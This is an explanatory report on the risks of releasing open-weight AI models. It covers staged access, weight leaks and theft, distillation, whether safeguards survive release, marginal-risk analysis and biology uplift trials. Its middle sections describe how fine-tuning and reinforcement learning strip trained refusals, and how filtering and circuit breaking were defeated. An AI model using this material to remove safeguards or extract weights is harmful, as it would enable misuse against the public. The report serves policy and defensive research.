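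Companies do not always choose their early users alone. The US government has a "trusted partner" programme that lets companies use the most advanced models before the public can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" pick early users, partly because outside auditors who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it.

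### Rules for moving up the ladder

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only in proportion to the evidence that it is safe. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, through an application process like the one for UK Biobank's medical records. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that does not expose the weights. The proposal is an outline, and Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests.

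Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) give a more definite rule in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. A developer whose model is near, at or above the frontier should first offer access without releasing the weights. It should release them only if no substantial risks or harms emerge over "a sufficient time period", during which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Barrett and colleagues do not say how long this period should be, but they want the longest and deepest testing for models that go beyond the frontier. They also suggest that a developer planning an open release may judge its model's position relative to the frontier by comparing it with other open models. By that comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at the frontier in December 2026, even though it trailed the best closed models.

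A trial period with few incidents is useful evidence about accidents and everyday misuse, but weaker evidence about determined attackers. During the trial they face filters, monitoring and bans that no longer apply once the weights are released. Attackers who expect the release may also wait for it.

In November 2026, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) ask developers to measure what a skilled and well-funded group could get the model to do after fine-tuning it. Developers then consider this capability together with where people will use the model and who might misuse it. A release is unacceptable if these three factors together outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm.

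The result puts each model in one of three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone removed its safeguards. A yellow-zone model gets restricted or staged access. A red-zone model exceeds a risk threshold in an area such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and the developer suspends its release until a new evaluation. Tse and colleagues would set the thresholds lower for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer cannot intervene later. They also want developers to review the combined effect of successive releases, since small increases in risk can add up.

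| Proposal | What it measures | Who decides | What blocks publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Evidence of safety against specific threats | Developers, using standards from safety institutes and other experts | No credible evidence that the developer can keep the risks in check |
| Barrett and colleagues | Harms during a closed period, and the results of testing | The developer | Substantial risks or harms, or too little confidence in risk management |
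| Tse and colleagues | Capability after fine-tuning, conditions of use, likely attackers and society's resilience | The developer | A crossed red line, or yellow-zone risks that call for partial access |

The framework by Tse and colleagues is the most useful of these for a developer about to publish, because it involves testing the model in the form that attackers would have. But it relies on an overall judgement with no fixed formula, and developers who want to publish will make that judgement themselves. Resilience is especially hard to judge because it varies greatly between countries, and published weights can be downloaded in all of them at once. A developer would therefore have to consider the countries least able to cope.

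All three proposals also depend on voluntary compliance. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Leaks of licensed weights

Meta's LLaMA is the best-known failure of the sixth rung. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion weights, and reviewed researchers' applications individually. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Programmers soon had the smallest version running on ordinary laptops. In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

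According to Solaiman, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion also leaked, 12 days after its hosted release and before their planned publication. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that the customer had received early. Mistral's chief executive said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps identify where a file came from. Watermarks can deter leaks and help find the person responsible, but they don't let a company retrieve a leaked file.

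The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of holders. If each holder independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, the probability of at least one leak among *n* holders is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, the risk is about 10% with ten holders and about 63% with a hundred. The 1% is illustrative, and holders with more to lose will be more careful. Still, licensing weights to hundreds of researchers is probably best seen as a delayed public release. Solaiman calls such gating unreliable but thinks it creates a useful barrier. For a model that would be dangerous in public, it would be safer to use the protected computers that Carter and Butchello suggest.

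### Theft and distillation

Thieves can also steal weights that a developer has never shared. In 2024 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed 38 methods of attack, ranging from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the 1.4-terabyte compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 13 days to copy out, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit does not help if somebody walks out with a disk or compresses the file much further.

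Theft weakens the case for restriction only partly, because a government that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, whereas publication also gives them to every criminal. Andreessen's objection about poor security still applies when the main worry is a rival state.

Distillation lets someone imitate a hosted model without breaking into the company's systems. They send the model many requests, collect the answers and train another model on them. In March 2023 a Stanford team used 52,000 examples written by a closed OpenAI model to fine-tune the smallest version of LLaMA, another company's leak-prone model. The work cost less than $600 in total and produced a chatbot that followed instructions far better than the original LLaMA model.

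Shevlane suggested limiting how many requests each user can make. A company can get round this by opening more accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily look like ordinary use. Identity checks make fraudulent accounts harder to open, but they also burden honest customers.

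Someone who distills a hosted model, by training another model on its answers, does not obtain the original weights and still needs a capable model to start from. They also cannot directly copy answers that the hosted model refuses to give. Distillation spreads general skill at programming or reasoning more easily than specific dangerous knowledge. Attackers can use general skill too, so hosting a model slows the spread of its abilities but does not stop it.

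### Who gets left out

Vetting wrongly refuses some applicants and wrongly admits others. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company complained that OpenAI had refused them even after they passed its ID check. Anthropic had accepted the same person at once. The researcher suspected a bug, and customer support had no way to pass the case on. One complaint is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why applicants need a way to appeal.

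Some of the criteria also favour large, established organisations. A company with a security department can easily describe its defensive work and contribution to cybersecurity, but this may be harder for a volunteer who maintains a widely used program or the only computer technician at a small hospital. Foreigners face further obstacles. An earlier OpenAI identity check for software developers, for example, accepted government ID only from countries the company supported. Both defenders and attackers who fail these checks may turn to open-weight models.

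Critics also object that structured access leaves a few companies in charge of an important technology. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead of companies. He also doubts that open release always helps the weak, since an employer can use software to monitor workers who cannot use it to monitor the employer. These points make a good case for public oversight of access decisions, but a much weaker one for letting companies decide alone, which is mostly how the current programmes work.

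### A path to open release or a permanent restriction

Supporters of staged access disagree about where it should end. Barrett and colleagues think a developer can publish a model's weights after a closed period if the evidence is good enough. They cite xAI, which offered Grok-1 to users in late 2023 and published the weights in March 2024, though they do not know what safety tests xAI ran. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI let security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

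Shevlane values hosted access partly because the developer can withdraw it if a danger appears later. On that view, there is no natural moment to give up control. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too capable for any safe form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They see this as a natural result of taking the risks seriously.

OpenAI published all of GPT-2 within nine months of announcing it, then moved to hosted access with GPT-3 and released no further open-weight language model until August 2025. Developers can charge for every request to a hosted model, so they have a commercial reason to withhold the weights, and a promise to publish "when it is safe" is easy to postpone indefinitely. A developer that intends to keep such a promise can say in advance which tests the model must pass, who will check the results and when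 it will next review the decision. The rules proposed so far leave most of these choices to the developer.

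## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

Developers could publish capable models with far less worry if the models' safeguards kept working on other people's computers. Much of the case for restricting weights is based on the assumption that safeguards do not keep working once the weights are released.

Filters, monitoring and account bans protect only the hosted version of a model. Released weights keep only the safeguards that came from training, which may have taught the model to refuse certain requests or left it without the knowledge to answer them.

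### Trained refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, after it has learned from an enormous amount of text. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an introduction for people in biosecurity policy, describes refusal training as a thin layer of behaviour on top of knowledge that stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer had consistently undone earlier protections. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

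OpenAI saw the same with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues had a copy of the model try many answers to harmful requests, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the kinds of answers that complied (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The trained copy refused almost none of the requests and kept its general abilities.

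People who want a model without safeguards rarely need to make one. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after the release, and Hugging Face offers thousands of similarly altered models. Once one skilled person has removed the safeguards and shared the result, anyone can download it. A safeguard on public weights therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share an altered copy, and it helps very little that most users could not remove it themselves.

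Some refusals fail even without tampering. When British and American government agencies tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out other offensive operations (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). Trained refusals are still useful in ordinary products, where nobody is trying to remove them.

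### Making refusals harder to remove

Researchers have tried to make trained safeguards more tamper-resistant, meaning more likely to keep working after someone with the weights tries to remove them. One approach simulates the attack during training. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model to produce harmful output, sees how the safeguard fails, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack makes less progress. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous subjects disrupt its internal activity and keep it from giving a useful answer.

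O'Brien and colleagues report that by 2025 the best of these methods could withstand fine-tuning on dozens or hundreds of examples, but not more. In their own tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after they fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so an attacker would not have needed dangerous material to defeat it.

Results were hard to compare because each group of researchers chose its own attacks and assumed a different attacker. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests, with nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. It tries different settings for each pairing of attack and model, to represent an attacker who keeps adjusting a known method until it works. This is more realistic than assuming an attacker who gives up after trying one combination of settings.

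Results since then have been mostly discouraging. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concluded in May that simple attacks can defeat these defences, which means that even an unsophisticated attacker could succeed. A month later, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) returned to training against simulated attacks, this time on a larger scale. More computing may improve this approach, but designers can train a model only against attacks they can simulate, and attackers can invent others.

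### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using the full collection of text for some models and filtered versions for others.

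The filter used a list of technical terms taken from about 24,000 scientific documents on subjects related to biological weapons. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing that training required.

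O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. One question asks which mutations appeared when H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, the kind of detail that the US biosecurity board wanted to withhold in 2011. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

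The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that had been filtered out. The models recovered some of the missing knowledge but stayed well below the unfiltered model, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the earlier defences. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge.

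This is probably the best result so far for a safeguard built into the weights, but it was tested against attacks with small budgets. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost over $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, since the question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. That obstacle may shrink as AI models get better at finding and sorting scientific papers. Where suitable data are already public, recovery can be very cheap. Maiwald and colleagues restored filtered protein models for less than $80.

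A more basic weakness is that a model can use facts in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another AI model write a question about each. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could find such a passage itself.

They reply that a person with the same search engine could find the passage too, so the model adds little. That is reasonable for a model that only repeats what it reads, but less reassuring for a strong model that can compare twenty papers, notice where they disagree and explain how they apply to the user's problem.

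Adding circuit breaking closed part of this gap, because the models then failed to answer even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, using documents that an AI model had rewritten to contain errors. This did not help, and the filtered models' scores often rose, perhaps because text that sounded like biology made them better at guessing.

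### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models, to limit its ability to exploit software flaws, which is mostly a skill. The company had noticed that its models got steadily better at this as it trained them further. It traced the improvement to security material in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both from the new model's training and kept the general coding tasks.

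The company then compared the result with a similar version that had kept the material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering therefore reduced the improvement over K3 from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by only about a sixth.

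One reason may be that Moonshot started late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the newer model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), but did not claim to have made the model harmless. The filtering made a difference by that modest standard. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than that, while the released version scored lower.

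The comparison measured how well the model hacks as published, not after an attacker has modified it. An attacker with the weights would next fine-tune the model on security exercises, which are easy to find online. Since the model already solves four tasks in five, restoring its ability to solve the rest might take little training. A developer could measure this by doing the same fine-tuning before release.

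### Facts and skills

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts. For example, a model can learn which mutation had a certain effect only from the few documents that report it and any that repeat them. If the filter catches nearly all of these, the model would have to work out the fact itself.

Filtering is less reliable at preventing general tendencies than at removing precise knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that their models, after the usual safety training, were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that filtering did not consistently help them resist fine-tuning. They suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, so it can learn these tendencies from almost anything.

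Adding text to a model's training data may shape its tendencies better than removing text. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment in which extra documents about well-behaved AI cut a model's misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Some of the benefit survived ordinary later training, but an attacker would train directly against the good behaviour.

Hacking skill is also hard to filter out. To exploit a flaw, a model has to follow what a program does with its memory and notice where the programmer made a mistake. It learns this from ordinary debugging, which is among the main things customers pay for. A filter strict enough to keep the model from learning to hack would remove much of what makes it good at programming. Moonshot wanted to keep general coding ability, which limited how much hacking ability it could remove.

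The same distinction applies in biology. Knowing which of a pathogen's mutations are dangerous is factual knowledge, but working out why an experiment failed is closer to a skill, and a model can learn it from harmless experiments. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other sets of biological data. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biological data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology. But halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, since a model may learn as much from one good explanation as from two.

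### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would

Because refusals are easy to remove, a developer can assume that they will fail and measure how dangerous the model is without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff, specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

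They fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion weights, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods. For biology, they trained it to search the web, answer specialist questions and find deliberate errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

They compared the results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, and, in biology, with those of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" risk under its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The results below come from Wallace and colleagues and from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

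| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Lower | About the same |
| Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | 80% | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher |
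| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Not given | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not given | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Unaided attacks on simulated networks | Not given | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

Four of the tests had an expert score, and gpt-oss beat it only on the long answers. The model card also ranks o3 first on practical knowledge, but its results are for a slightly later version of gpt-oss. The hacking training made little difference, mainly because the model failed through poor planning and clumsy use of tools, which a few hundred challenges did not fix. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the High level and added little to what other open models could already do, and it published the weights.

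The conclusion could be too optimistic. Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, which an attacker might collect. They also used fairly simple tools and no examples of newly discovered software flaws. But they did not fine-tune the rival models either, so the true gap between gpt-oss and those models was probably smaller than it looked. Three outside groups and individuals reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

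The method is clearly better than counting how often the published model refuses, but Petropoulos and colleagues complain that OpenAI applied it by its own rules without outside oversight. They also complain that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss did not depend on any safeguard surviving, because the model was not very dangerous even without safeguards. That reason will stop applying as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level, and that developers will then need new methods to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

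### What would make a safeguard durable

The word "durable" means little until the tester says who is attacking. Zhang wants developers to write this down before they begin, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial, and proposes six attributes:

- technical skill
- knowledge of the subject
- organisation
- equipment and other infrastructure
- money
- time

With such a description, a reader could see at once that *Deep Ignorance* tested a safeguard against about $100 of computing, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least 10,000 times as much.

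For a model with a seriously dangerous ability, a convincing test would set an attacker like OpenAI's against a safeguard like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Several independent teams would get the weights, a budget in the millions, a search engine and the documents that the filter had removed. They could combine fine-tuning with supplying text to the model, and would test the altered model on realistic tasks, because multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of whether it could guide someone through a project. The model would also have to be close in size to those that people want to publish. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody knows whether filtering holds up as well at that scale.

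It would be reasonable to call the safeguard durable if the teams made nothing more dangerous than they could have made from already public models for the same money. None of the safeguards described above has passed such a test, and the combined attack in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering and circuit breaking together would fail it.

Safeguards would need to pass tests by a wide margin. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Published weights also stay available as computing gets cheaper and attacks improve, so a safeguard that costs $1 million to break in the year of release may cost far less to break a few years later.

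## How much extra risk a release adds

OpenAI published gpt-oss because it judged that the model would add little danger when similar open models were already available. This kind of comparison estimates marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. A dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if people who want to do harm can already download an equally capable one.

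### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues complained that research on the dangers of open models rarely compared the models with what was already available. A model that gives accurate information about a pathogen adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. They proposed six steps to work through separately for each kind of misuse, and tried them on two examples, one of which was making fake sexual images of real people.

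| Step | What the analyst asks | Answer for fake sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | People already used Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had made over 100,000 such images |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Social media platforms can take images down |
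| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Non-experts can easily make images of a specific person, and several have done so |
| 5. New defences | How easily could society respond? | The models run on phones and laptops, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but platforms can remove versions built for this purpose |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the analysis assume? | Models that are already public will stay in use, even if later ones are safer |

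Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here. In their other example, software that finds security flaws automatically, they saw little added risk in 2024, assuming defenders would keep better access to such tools than attackers.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six did not show that open models made society less safe, though their findings were not necessarily wrong. The check helped explain why the debate had been so bad-tempered. One person might show that a model writes convincing scam emails, another might reply that spam filters would catch them, and both could be right because they were addressing different steps.

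The framework also made restriction harder to argue for, because its advocates now had to show that releasing a model would add risk, not just that the model was dangerous. Within months, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarised the framework's six steps. Tse and colleagues ask developers to compare a model with existing tools and closed models before publishing it, and to test it most thoroughly if it exceeds the best closed ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI, an American start-up, applied the idea of added risk to its first open-weight model.

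How much risk a release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. A model may let people do much more than they could with a search engine, but no more than they could with last month's best open model. Compared with offering the same model through an API, publishing the weights adds risk only to the extent that the API's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they do. They also concede that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits against the risk.

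### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer must choose between publishing a model's weights and offering the model only through an API. Let *B* be the extra monthly benefit to society of publishing, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, and *d* the amount by which publishing raises the monthly chance of one. Publishing is better when *B* exceeds *d* × *L*.

The figures that follow are invented. If *B* is $1 billion and *L* is $10 trillion, the two sides are equal when *d* is 1 in 10,000. A smaller added chance favours publishing and a larger one favours restriction.

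Two years without a catastrophe after the release would be very weak evidence of which side of that line a model was on. The probability of getting through two years without one would be 99.8% at the break-even chance and 97.6% at ten times that chance. Analysts therefore have to estimate *d* indirectly, from how many people might attempt an attack and how much the model would help them.

Suppose a rival will publish equally capable weights in *T* months, whatever this developer does. Publishing now brings *T* months of extra benefit and *T* months of extra risk, so its net value is *T* × (*B* − *d* × *L*). If *d* is 1 in 20,000, the expected loss is $500 million a month and publishing is worth a net $500 million a month. That comes to $6 billion if the rival is a year behind and $1.5 billion if the rival is three months behind. The decision therefore matters less when a rival will publish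 soon, but the better choice stays the same.

The decision can change if people use the delay to prepare, for example by fixing software or screening more DNA orders. If that preparation is worth *D*, waiting is worthwhile when *T* × (*d* × *L* − *B*) + *D* is greater than zero. In the three-month case, *D* has to exceed $1.5 billion. Suppose the preparation would lower the monthly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 25,000 for the following two years. That would reduce expected losses by $100 million a month, or $2.4 billion in total, so the developer should wait.

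Only preparation that depends on the delay counts towards *D*. A developer cannot justify waiting by pointing to repairs that hospitals would have made just as quickly after the release. A short lead also means that waiting has few drawbacks but leaves little time to prepare. Open models were about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026, so a company that published one of those closed models then would have been in roughly this position.

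### When each release seems to add nothing

This reasoning can go badly wrong when two developers follow it at once. Suppose their models are equally capable and publishing either one would raise the monthly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 5,000. With the same invented loss, the expected cost is $2 billion a month, twice the benefit.

When two developers have equally good models, each may expect the other to publish its weights. If the other does, a second release adds no risk, because attackers will have an equally good model anyway. Both developers therefore publish, and each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference, even though none of the resulting harm would have happened if both had withheld their weights.

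Developers usually release a series of models, each a little more capable than the last. The second *International AI Safety Report* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable by itself. If each of ten releases multiplied the probability of an attack by 1.05, the probability would end up 63% higher.

Reflection AI's standard is vulnerable to this problem. The company rates a model's risk as "Limited" if it does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". Each model that passes can become part of the comparison for the next, so the standard may loosen without anyone deciding that it should.

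Developers could avoid the drift by comparing each model with what was public on a fixed date, or by estimating the combined risk of a group of releases. Either method would show how the total risk grows, but a developer that held back alone would still lose customers and prevent very little. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework can show where developers need to coordinate but cannot make them do it.

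### Testing how much AI helps novices

Biological weapons are a good test of the framework because researchers have run experiments on the fourth step. The experiments measure uplift, which is how much better someone can do a harmful task with a tool than without it.

An early attempt was a 2023 hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Participants could search the web and use two versions of Llama 2, one with Meta's safeguards and one fine-tuned to remove them at a cost of about $200. The version with safeguards usually refused to help, while the other nearly always tried to. Nobody found everything they needed within the one to three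 hours they spent, though one participant came very close.

The hackathon showed how cheaply people could remove safeguards, but not how much the altered model helped, because no group worked with a search engine alone. Kapoor and colleagues counted it among the six incomplete studies. Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the information was already public, and replied that a model saves people from finding and understanding scattered papers, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. This is plausible, but they needed a control group to test it.

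*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, including troubleshooting questions about virology experiments. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts without AI on three of the four sets that the experts had attempted.

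Nearly 90% of the participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Most of the models named in the study were closed. If safeguards on hosted models were that weak in mid-2025, open release added less risk at the time than the uplift figures alone would suggest.

Laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory with a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to choose their own materials and work out their own methods. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without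 the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

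Specialists had expected a much larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people beforehand, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. Hong and colleagues report the prediction as 27% with AI and 12% without.

So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a tenfold improvement but provides little evidence about a doubling.

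### Why the results differ

The two trials used models of about the same age, so better models cannot explain the gap. Participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the participants had to do. An expert who writes a troubleshooting question has already identified the problem and described it in the right words. A novice at the bench may not notice that the cells look unhealthy, let alone know what to ask. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a pipette or keep a dish sterile.

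Novices also struggled to recognise bad advice. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, so although the AI group ordered supplies sooner, it ordered the right ones no more often. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Even on the computer-based problems, Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them.

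*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, takes the two trials as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But a large study at Amazon found no material uplift in biology, even though the task was purely written. In that study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased AI model and others only a search engine, and experts scored the plans without knowing which had been used. The study found material uplift only for radiological weapons.

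The study defined "material" strictly, requiring the model to improve a score by at least a tenth of the scale and the improvement to be statistically significant both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Writing a whole plan also differs from answering a question, because a plan must cover obtaining materials, production and delivery, and a good answer about one stage does not make up for failure at another.

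Amazon dealt with the radiological result through further training and better content moderation, and the model then passed a second test. A developer that published the weights could no longer enforce the moderation, and others could undo the training. An uplift study of a hosted model with its safeguards working can therefore understate the risk of publishing the model's weights.

### A developer tests its own open model

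Reflection AI used an uplift trial to help decide whether to publish Beam. It gave ten novices access to Beam and ten access to Kimi K3, which was already public. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, and an expert checked each plan for 14 necessary elements. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user who scored 56 accounted for most of the difference. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

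The trial gives a reasonable, though weak, answer to the marginal question, since nothing in it suggests that Beam is worse than Kimi K3. The broader conclusion is less secure. Like the 2023 hackathon, the trial had no group without AI. Ten people are also too few to reveal rare successes. If nobody in a group of ten succeeds, the true success rate could still be about one in four. Averages can also mislead because one successful attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the person who scored 56 may deserve more attention than the eight Kimi users who scored nothing.

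Refusals may explain part of Beam's low score. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. An attacker could train Beam to stop refusing, so a better trial would have used a copy with the refusals removed.

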